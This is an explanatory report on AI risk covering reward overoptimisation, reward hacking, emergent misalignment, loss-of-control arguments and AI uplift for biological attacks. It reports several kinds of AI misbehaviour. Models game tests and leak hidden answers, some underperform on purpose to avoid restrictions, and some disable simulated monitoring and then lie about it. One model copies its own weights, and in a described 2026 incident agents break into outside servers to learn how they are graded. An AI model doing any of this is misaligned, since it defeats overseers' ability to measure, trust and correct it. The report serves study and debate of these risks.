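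Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. If this rough rule held exactly, a developer who wanted to double the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion. More human feedback helps, but it is an expensive way to make heavy optimisation safe.

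Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always improve results at first and then worsen them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. This proxy still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest score finds the best one. Other proxies may make results worse from the start, or worse at first and better later. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the kinds of behaviour that optimisation selects for.

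### Objectives that leave something out

One such error is to leave out something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this omission must eventually do more harm than good. In its mathematical model, the world has several attributes, and people always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. A robot receives an objective that includes only some of the attributes and keeps improving the world by that measure indefinitely.

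Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total benefit is the sum of these four values, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers tell the system to optimise only revenue and engagement.

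Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each and diversity and well-being at about 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to a maximum of 20, when all four values are 5. But shifting more resources would still increase the system's objective, which is the sum of revenue and engagement. If it continues until diversity and well-being are at zero, revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each, and the total falls to 14.1. The objective has then risen from 6 to 14.1, but the designers are worse off than at the start.

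The damage in this version is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers worlds in which an omitted attribute can fall much further. It states that optimising any incomplete objective will eventually push people's overall benefit below any level we care to name, if two conditions hold:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
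- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The first condition is plausible when extra amounts of a good thing matter less and less, as they often do. The result holds whatever method the robot uses and whichever attributes the designers include, as long as they leave out at least one.

The theorem also assumes that the objective never changes and that the robot pursues it to the limit. In practice, companies change their objectives and switch systems off. A limited optimiser might also stop near the best point, as the content system would have done if it had run out of time at a total of 20. The theorem does not specify when the harm must occur, so it could come long after someone would have replaced the system.

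Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that relaxing the assumptions can remove the harm. If the robot leaves every omitted attribute exactly as it was, gains on the objective are real gains. This is hard because designers would need to protect things they have not thought of. Alternatively, people can regularly update the objective so that it always covers what currently matters most. That works if the robot does not waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and never obstructs people who want to change its objective.

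### Rare but enormous errors

Another common safeguard is to penalise a chatbot during training for moving too far from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence. Developers hope the reward model will be accurate for answers similar to those it has already seen. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this safeguard can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not vanishingly rare. Wealth is heavy-tailed because a few people own thousands of times more than the average person, unlike height, where nobody reaches even twice the adult average.

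Suppose a chatbot gives a normal answer 9,999 times out of 10,000, and once gives a strange answer that the reward model overrates by a million points. That single answer raises the average score by 100. The KL penalty stays small because the chatbot has hardly changed, provided the starting model already had some small chance of giving the strange answer. With heavy-tailed errors, a system can reach any score this way without becoming more useful.

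If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, true quality can instead rise without limit as developers relax the penalty, at least in the mathematical model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* also shows that the same difference between heavy and light tails appears without any KL penalty, if a system picks at random among options that score above a high threshold. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a different method and reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that Goodhart's law is weak when errors are bell-shaped, but that when errors have a heavier tail than the goal, the highest-scoring options can get worse as their scores rise.

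Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two reward models that anyone can download, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They examined the scores of tens of thousands of texts and also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test of the larger model was ambiguous. Even with the best text the search found, a chatbot would have needed a large KL divergence for a tiny gain in score.

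The finding is reassuring only about those two models. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the scores, not of the errors. Their optimistic result also requires errors to be unrelated to quality, and they doubt that this is true. They also point out that heavy tails are common in the real world, so a reward that depends on money earned or users gained might have much heavier tails than the scores a reward model gives to paragraphs.

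"Catastrophic" here means that optimisation achieves nothing and the chatbot ends up no more useful than the starting model, which is not a catastrophe in the ordinary sense.

### Incompetence and goal misgeneralisation

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish failures of specification, learning and execution, and warn against automatically blaming the objective for a bad result. Overoptimisation starts with a failure of specification. Goal misgeneralisation is a failure of learning, in which the designers reward the right thing but the system learns a different goal that happened to produce the same behaviour during training. Plain incompetence is a failure of execution.

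A warehouse robot might earn a point whenever a parcel passes a scanner. It is overoptimising if it carries one parcel past the scanner again and again, but incompetent if it keeps dropping parcels. A different failure can occur even when the objective is fine. If the designers reward the robot for delivering parcels to the loading bay, and the bay in the training warehouse has a green door, the robot may learn to look for green doors. In a new building, it would then skilfully deliver everything to an office with a green door.

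We can often tell these cases apart by comparing the score with the real outcome. The overoptimising robot's score rises while its deliveries fall. The incompetent robot does badly on both. The robot that learned the wrong goal did well on both in training but does badly on both in the new building. More skill would fix the incompetent robot's problem, but it would make the overoptimising robot's behaviour worse, because a faster robot can pass the scanner more often.

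### Reward hacking in current models

Researchers can count cases of reward hacking in current models more easily than they can trace a full overoptimisation curve. The two differ slightly, because a programming assistant that finds the answer key has hacked its reward but may only have left the real task undone, without making anything worse.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often language models exploited shortcuts in tasks that required software tools. The rates ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Several other models, including GPT-4o, stayed below 1%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to change a task's constraints to succeed, especially on harder versions of the task.

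A model that never cheats on one benchmark may still cheat on another, and harder tasks seem to lead to more cheating. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading models programming problems that were new to them, in an environment with no way to look up the answers. Nearly every model tried to look them up anyway. Models searched the project's history for the official fix, then the files that store that history, and finally the whole computer for a newer copy of the code or hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems.

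The attempts in this experiment could not succeed, so the models gained nothing from them. Gui argues that the models learned the shortcut in training environments that did leak answers, and that the habit is not a sign of intelligence. If this is right, the behaviour began as reward hacking and now looks more like goal misgeneralisation, since the models keep searching for leaked answers when there are none. The attempts are well documented, but Gui's account of their origin is an interpretation.

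METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reports in its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that would take a person eight hours or more involved cheating. This figure is not comparable with the benchmark's 13.9%, because it excludes failed runs and covers only very long tasks.

Cheating on this scale makes it hard to measure what models can do. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task did not allow. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

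METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains, this is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR used more than 100 programming tasks, and the result depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
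|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure may be too harsh, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success treats the ability to find a hidden answer as the ability to write the program. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models.

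METR adds that how often a model cheats can depend on the wording of prompts and instructions. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, although METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions. In the evaluation, the model cheated and sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, but METR took some comfort from how openly it misbehaved. If a later model cheated much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

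Systems can also raise a score by changing a model's instructions rather than the model itself. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an experiment by Wahi (2026) in which an automated change to a prompt raised a score from 23.1% to 80.0%. The score measured how well the model's stated reasons matched the expected ones. The model had copied the expected vocabulary but was no more precise at identifying defects. In a separate incident, wrong labels in the data led the process to delete correct compliance rules in pursuit of a better score, which did real but small damage.

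### From a worse result to a catastrophe

The harms measured in these experiments were far from catastrophic. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, zero on the reward scale was defined as the quality of the starting chatbot, so the worst that happened was bad text. The models that METR and Gui tested cheated on programming tasks. Even if models cheated on 100% of such tasks, we could infer little about the chance of a million deaths, because the cheating rate doesn't measure what the system controls, how far the damage could spread or whether people could stop it.

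The theory has a similar gap. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that the well-known papers on Goodhart's law, including the one on omitted attributes, do not try to identify which models would be informative about an extinction-level version of the law. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) similarly complain that existing results typically do not distinguish a disappointing outcome from a catastrophic one. They propose two reference points: how well things would go if nobody deployed the AI system, and how well they would go if the world developed in a way unrelated to what people want.

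The second is usually far worse, because people have spent centuries arranging the world to suit themselves. A city that nobody improves for a year still has clean water, but it would lose it if something rearranged its pipes and power lines with no regard for the inhabitants. On this view, an AI system performs catastrophically when it undoes benefits that earlier human effort created. A chatbot whose answers have only fallen back to their original quality has not come close to doing that.

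*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a companion paper by the same three researchers, accepts that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that developers can usually fix them by changing the objective. But it proves that, under certain conditions, a system that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes in a complex world will cause a catastrophe if it is capable enough. Under the same conditions, a simple system or one that acts at random is safe, because only an extraordinarily capable system can find the rare outcomes that score extremely well on the objective but are terrible for people.

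They also find that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results, much as stopping at d = 2 did in the worked case. Their result, like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, depends on the objective staying fixed. A system with a flawed objective is much less dangerous if people notice the flaw in time and can still change the objective or switch the system off.

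## From a flawed objective to loss of control: the argument and its critics

It takes a longer argument to explain how people might lose the ability to correct a system with a flawed objective. Alan Turing and other founders of computing already worried about this. Modern versions differ in detail but rely on roughly five premises:

1. People will build AI systems that are more capable than humans at most important tasks, including planning.
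2. Some of these systems will pursue goals that differ from what people want.
3. More resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, so these systems will tend to seek both.
4. People will fail to notice or correct this in time.
5. The result will be catastrophic.

A "goal" here is an outcome that a system's behaviour steers towards in many different situations. Having a goal in this sense does not require consciousness. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that developers already train systems to behave strategically, whether or not the systems experience anything.

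The conclusion depends on all five premises. If someone thinks each has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%. Two people who disagree moderately about each premise can therefore reach very different estimates for the whole argument.

AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments* sets out a similar argument and calls it the most suggestive one for extinction from AI, "though not watertight". It adds that the burden of proof is high because the destruction of everything is so improbable to begin with.

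### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known illustration comes from a 2003 paper by Nick Bostrom. Someone gives a highly intelligent AI system the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and the system turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. People are in the way because they use materials and energy that could go into paperclips, and because they might switch the system off, but it has no hostility toward them. Rendall and colleagues quote a similar comparison by Stephen Hawking, in which someone building a hydroelectric dam may flood an anthill without hating ants.

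The example illustrates premise 2, because a very intelligent system has a goal that nobody would endorse, and premise 3, because even a trivial goal gives it a reason to acquire resources. It also shows how a catastrophe could follow without malice. But Bostrom assumes that someone has built such a system and that nobody stops it, so the example is no evidence for premises 1 or 4.

Bostrom gave the ideas behind premises 2 and 3 their usual names in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain intermediate aims, because these would help them achieve a wide range of final goals in many situations. His examples are survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence,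 better technology and more resources. Stephen Omohundro had made a similar argument in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008).

Both theses are weaker than the premises they are used to support. Orthogonality means that a highly intelligent system could have a terrible goal, not that anyone is likely to build one. Instrumental convergence means that power would be useful, but seeking it may not be worth the effort or risk. Few people rob banks, for example, even though money would help with almost everyone's plans.

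### Whether anyone will build such a system

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, rejects premise 1 for language models. He argues that systems trained mainly on text lack a working model of the physical world and cannot plan well enough to reach human-level intelligence. If he is right, the danger is further away than many people think. But premise 1 does not depend on language models, and LeCun is working on a different design that he hopes will do better.

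The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and call "superintelligence" incoherent as people usually conceive of it. The political scientist James Fearon similarly asks how anyone can usefully define something we supposedly cannot conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that being hard to conceive of does not make a threat improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. This answers Fearon's objection but gives no reason to expect superintelligence.

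People who expect AI to surpass humans quickly often point to games. According to *The Problem*, an essay arguing that advanced AI is extremely dangerous, AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about Go to far surpassing every human player in three days. Go suits machines unusually well because the rules never change and a program can play millions of games against itself, each with a clear result, whereas nobody can run millions of trials on a real economy.

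AI research may be a better test, since systems that improved their own designs could advance quickly. Rendall and colleagues see early signs of this in the important role programming agents now play in AI engineering. An August 2026 essay listed in AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance* uses two case studies to argue that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. But Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people could lose control of it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Wang knows more than most outsiders about what is in development, but the business he runs benefits if investors believe him.

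### How a system could acquire the wrong goal

The warehouse robot that learned to look for green doors was invented, but Bengio and colleagues describe a real case of goal misgeneralisation. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

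One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out what is morally right and do it. Rendall and colleagues reply that philosophers disagree about whether intelligent beings would converge on the same moral truths, and that a system that knew those truths might still not act on them, just as a fraudster may understand that fraud is wrong and commit it anyway.

Narayanan and Kapoor object on more practical grounds that an AI system has to do well in less important jobs before anyone lets it run a factory, and a system that took commands as literally as the paperclip maximiser would fail there. If a company's purchasing software responded to "get more staples" by spending the annual budget on staples, the company would not put it in charge of anything larger. This makes the paperclip story an unlikely description of how things would go wrong. The objection offers less reassurance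 about a system that behaves well in tests and differently elsewhere, and Bengio and colleagues report that leading models now regularly recognise when someone is testing them.

Researchers have found ways to produce such a gap between testing and use. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) builds on a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained a language model to write insecure computer code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many others.

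Betley and colleagues used deliberately harmful training data, which a developer might avoid. Anthropic's November 2025 study, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, is therefore more relevant to overoptimisation. They taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it in real programming environments where it could use them. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, including attempts at sabotage. This connects premise 2 to the reward hacking that developers already see, although the researchers made cheating easier to learn by telling the model about the cheats first.

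Developers have several apparent remedies. They can mix in a larger amount of harmless data, train on harmless data afterwards, or tell the model during training that cheating is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to see itself as breaking rules. *Conditional misalignment* reports that these methods may only hide the problem. The treated models behaved well on standard tests and simple questions, but when the researchers added cues from the original training, the models again misbehaved in ways they had never practised.

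Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer a less alarming interpretation. They used the model's internal representations from before the harmful training to measure how similar each test question was to the training data. After training, the model behaved worse on questions closer to that data. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance and bad behaviour was −0.73, where −1 would mean that bad behaviour always decreased as distance increased. They found no general "misalignment direction" shared by different models, and they argue that the effect is fundamentally different from the model adopting an evil personality.

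The two studies are compatible, since a cue from the original training presumably makes a question more similar to that training. If Li and colleagues are right, testers who know what a model was trained on can predict where it will misbehave and look there. Their finding also weakens the case that these models acquired a single hidden goal, which the rest of the argument requires. A model can behave badly on some kinds of question, and so be a hazard, without having any long-term plan.

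### A bad target and a bid for power

A system can maximise a bad target without seeking power or deceiving people. A recommendation system that fills people's screens with angry posts is pursuing a bad target. If it also copied itself to another company's servers so that its developers could not change the target, it would be seeking power. If it showed calmer posts whenever an auditor was watching, it would be deceiving the auditor.

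Some researchers, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, list faulty proxies, deception and power-seeking as separate hazards because they call for different remedies. Developers can usually fix a faulty proxy once they see the damage, but a deceptive system hides the damage and a power-seeking one obstructs the fix. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) focuses on power-seeking rather than on misalignment more broadly.

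An AI system could also seek power because its owners told it to, without any flaw in its objective. Rendall and colleagues suggest that states will ask for AI that expands their influence, and that systems that prioritize gaining power will outcompete those that don't.

Critics of premise 3 argue that current systems are not maximisers. A language model answers a question and stops, and much of its behaviour imitates what people have written. It does not calculate which action would produce the most of some quantity. Bostrom's paperclip story also depends on a goal with no upper limit. A system with the goal of making ten paperclips by Tuesday would have much less reason to take the rest of the Earth's resources.

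The argument does not require a literal maximiser, however. Carlsmith's version concerns systems with three properties: advanced capabilities, the ability to make and carry out plans, and enough understanding of the world to see what power over people would make possible. Such a system could seek power as part of an ordinary plan. Bostrom argues in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that extra resources might make success slightly more certain even for a system with a limited goal. Whether the system would seek them depends on how much it values that extra certainty and what it risks by trying.

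An incident in July 2026 was a partial test of this argument. OpenAI was evaluating agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, when hundreds of them reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) recount in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the agents were trying to find out how the evaluation would be graded. They gained access to other people's computers because it was useful for getting a good score, even though they were not paperclip maximisers.

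Mogull (2026), in *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked*, stresses that the AI pursued the objective it had rather than turning on people. On this reading, the incident was reward hacking on a larger scale. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks whether a smarter system with the same motive would resist being switched off if that would prevent a good score. It also reports Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a "rogue AI" that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. The July agents were in the first group. They sought access as a means to an end, as instrumental convergence would lead us to expect, but that is much weaker evidence that they would resist being switched off.

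### Whether people would notice and respond in time

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, they say, the systems need sufficient capabilities and a tendency to use them against human control, and people need to deploy them where they have the opportunity to do harm. A customer-service chatbot has little chance to copy itself, whatever its goals, but an agent with access to a cloud-computing account might be able to.

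In February 2026, they judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities but not at levels that would allow loss of control. Much of their evidence comes from laboratories:

- When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about what they had done.
- Some models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.
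- One model had the opportunity to copy what it had been led to regard as its own code and weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to new servers, and did so.

Researchers set up these situations to see whether such behaviour was possible, and telling a model to succeed "at all costs" comes close to requesting that behaviour. The models also usually failed in basic ways or got caught. They lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. A system would have to combine many abilities over a long period in the real world to take control from people, which Bengio and colleagues considered beyond the systems of the time. They also noted that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others consider it likely enough to deserve attention.

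The Hugging Face incident, five months later, weakens part of that assessment. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, about 700 agents took part in the attack and gained administrator access to several groups of servers. Hugging Face locked out the last of them on 13 July. OpenAI did not notice the attack until 19 July, when agents in a different test used keys left behind by the attackers to break into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and acknowledged that its agents had worked around technical controls and taken dangerous actions that nobody had directed.

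The evidence for premise 4 is mixed. The developer failed to notice for about a week, although it had built the agents and was running the test. But the victim noticed and stopped the attack, and the harm was small. Most of the agents had also stopped suddenly on 12 July, for reasons nobody has explained, so we don't know how hard they would have been to remove if they had kept going.

Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy that people could simply pull the plug on a superintelligent system. They argue that it could spread copies of itself through the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or break into critical systems and use them as leverage. They compare human control of it to small children controlling an adult. The comparison is persuasive only if a strong form of premise 1 is true. Locking out the agents of July 2026 worked.

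### The normal-technology objection

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can stay safe without solving alignment. They distinguish alignment from control, which means limiting what a system can do even if its goals are wrong, for example by restricting its permissions, isolating it from the internet and monitoring what it does. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that control without alignment is possible, does not seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthroughs.

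They argue that AI does harm through deployment, and that many people and institutions stand between a new capability and its effects. A bank can refuse to let software approve large payments, and a regulator can forbid it. Because these limits lie outside the AI system, the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. Society can also prepare for failures. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they favour spreading defences across society over trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, an approach that relies on a single point of control.

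AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, rejecting the claims that AI will spread slowly, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, and that control is enough without alignment. *AI is not normal technology* argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this does not mean AI resembles earlier technologies such as the electricity grid, which nobody had to worry would look for ways around its safety switches.

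The disagreement depends heavily on whether a capable system could get past the people who maintain the external limits on it. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Giving money to a cause is not clearly against a donor's interests, so the prediction may still be right. But it now seems less safe to assume that an AI system could not talk a staff member into relaxing a restriction.

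Kapoor and Narayanan changed some of their views in September 2026. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks before deployment, during development and testing. This concession is important because their original case relied on harm occurring at the deployment stage, and the July agents were still being evaluated. They also said they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. They now say that controlling agents is not a solved problem and will remain possible only with enough investment.

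They still think further spending on control will help more than further spending on alignment, and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. They also see support for their view that problems will appear gradually, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from able to cause serious harm, and the public reaction was fierce. This is a reasonable reading of 2026, but early warnings help only if developers act on them, and the next system may be better at hiding its behaviour.

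Other critics have changed their views less. The AI expert Jerry Kaplan, interviewed after the incident in Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, called extinction from AI "a made-up risk" that comes mainly from science fiction, and said it was about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow. According to Mounk, Kaplan has also argued that we may already have something like human-level general intelligence, so his objection is to a step after premise 1. But an idea's origin in science fiction is not evidence against it, and AI, unlike aliens, is known to have broken into a company's servers.

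### From lost control to catastrophe

AI Impacts lists a shortage of concrete, realistic scenarios as a general objection to the argument. Writing that a superintelligent system "takes over" is much easier than explaining which machines it uses, who maintains them, and why armies and governments fail to respond.

The usual reply is that people cannot expect to predict the methods of something much more intelligent than they are. A beginner can be confident of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing the grandmaster's moves in advance. But we know what both sides can do in chess, and have seen grandmasters beat beginners many times. Even a brilliant plan may need factories, experiments and the cooperation of many people to work in the physical world, and nobody has observed an AI system overcome those limits.

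Rendall and colleagues do name some steps. An AI could copy itself, hack critical systems, or offer its code and engineering instructions to a foreign government that hoped to gain from them. In their account, a conflict might also start because people feared that the AI was about to gain the upper hand and the AI expected to be shut down. Each would then have a reason to strike first, even if both preferred to cooperate. These steps explain more fully how people might lose control than how everyone would die.

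The missing steps matter most for extinction. A misaligned system might cause about a million deaths just by disrupting a large region's power and water supplies for long enough. Much then depends on which critical systems people connect to AI and what permissions they give it. People can still change these decisions, even if they never learn exactly what goals a system has.

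## Weaponisation by individuals and small groups: biological, chemical and cyber attack

Weaponisation means that a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. OpenAI's agents carried out a real attack when they broke into Hugging Face, but it was not weaponisation because nobody had told them to do it. It would have been if a criminal had directed them to attack. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project by itself. The main question in biology is how much AI helps people who already want to attack.

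An individual or small group usually lacks at least one of the laboratories, budgets and specialists that states already have, and AI might supply what is missing. Some groups certainly have the motive for a catastrophic attack. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world and released a poison on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. AI could help a similar group come closer to its aim. States' use of AI raises further dangers, such as autonomous weapons and nuclear escalation.

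### Uplift and the links of an attack

Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than without it. A chatbot that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who would have read the textbook anyway, so researchers usually compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of cyber attacks.

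An attacker who wants to kill a great many people must have the necessary knowledge, materials and practical skill, produce a working weapon, and release it so that it reaches its victims. Failure at any of these steps stops the attack, so the chance of success is the chances of getting past each step in turn, multiplied together.

AI could make one step of an attack much easier and barely change the overall risk. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out an attack. Of these, 100 have the knowledge, ten of those obtain the materials, and one succeeds. An AI model then gives the knowledge to the other 900. If they were as capable as the first 100 in every other way, there would be ten successful attacks instead of one. But the first 100 may have had the knowledge because they were trained scientists, who also had laboratory experience and access to suppliers. If only nine of the other 900 obtain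 the materials, and each of those nine has a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks rises by only 9%, from 1 to 1.09, even though ten times as many people have the knowledge.

Help at one link can also raise the final risk only so far. If 80% of attackers would get past a link anyway, perfect help there raises the final risk by at most a quarter. Modest help at every link can do much more, because the gains multiply. An attacker who became 1.5 times as likely to get past each of five links would be more than seven times as likely to succeed.

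Hendrycks and colleagues claim that the chance of an engineered pandemic killing millions is proportional to the number of people with the skills and technology to create a pathogen. They cite an estimate of 30,000 such people and argue that AI assistants could increase the number, and so the risk, by orders of magnitude. But an AI assistant supplies at most some of the skills, and not the technology. The risk would also be proportional only if newcomers were as likely to want an attack as the experts who can already carry one out, and they could be more or less likely. If people who spend years training as virologists are unusually unlikely to want to kill millions, the risk would grow faster than the number of capable people.

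Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-discovery system and it generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons in six hours. This added greatly to knowledge of possible agents, but an attacker needs only one and several are already known, so a longer list is little help to someone who cannot make anything on it.

Most of the concern about small groups causing a catastrophe is about biological weapons, because a contagious pathogen can spread by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of COVID-19's omicron variant, which infected about one in four Americans and one in two Europeans within 100 days of scientists identifying it. A chemical agent harms only the people exposed to what the attacker releases, so killing a million people would require making and spreading an enormous quantity.

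### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured uplift in a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks resembled the work of producing a virus, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Nobody taught the participants how to do them.

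The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it alongside the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety filters were switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each person was in.

In the AI group, 4 people (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the internet group. A difference of one person is almost no evidence about whether AI helped.

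The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), where 0.74 would mean that AI made success about a quarter less likely. Hong and colleagues added this analysis after the main result proved uninformative, which makes it weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

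Other results point toward a modest benefit. The researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group succeeded. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Partial progress matters because a determined group could keep trying for longer than the study's eight weeks.

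Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. Poor advice may partly explain this. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND examined the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect answers, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

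The trial covered only part of the chain. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, so they did not have to obtain materials or set anything up, and they did not have to join the tasks into a complete project. They also used models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced with more capable ones. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

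### What developers find in their own tests

Anthropic assesses its models for two categories of dangerous capability, "CB-1" and "CB-2". A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon with such potential.

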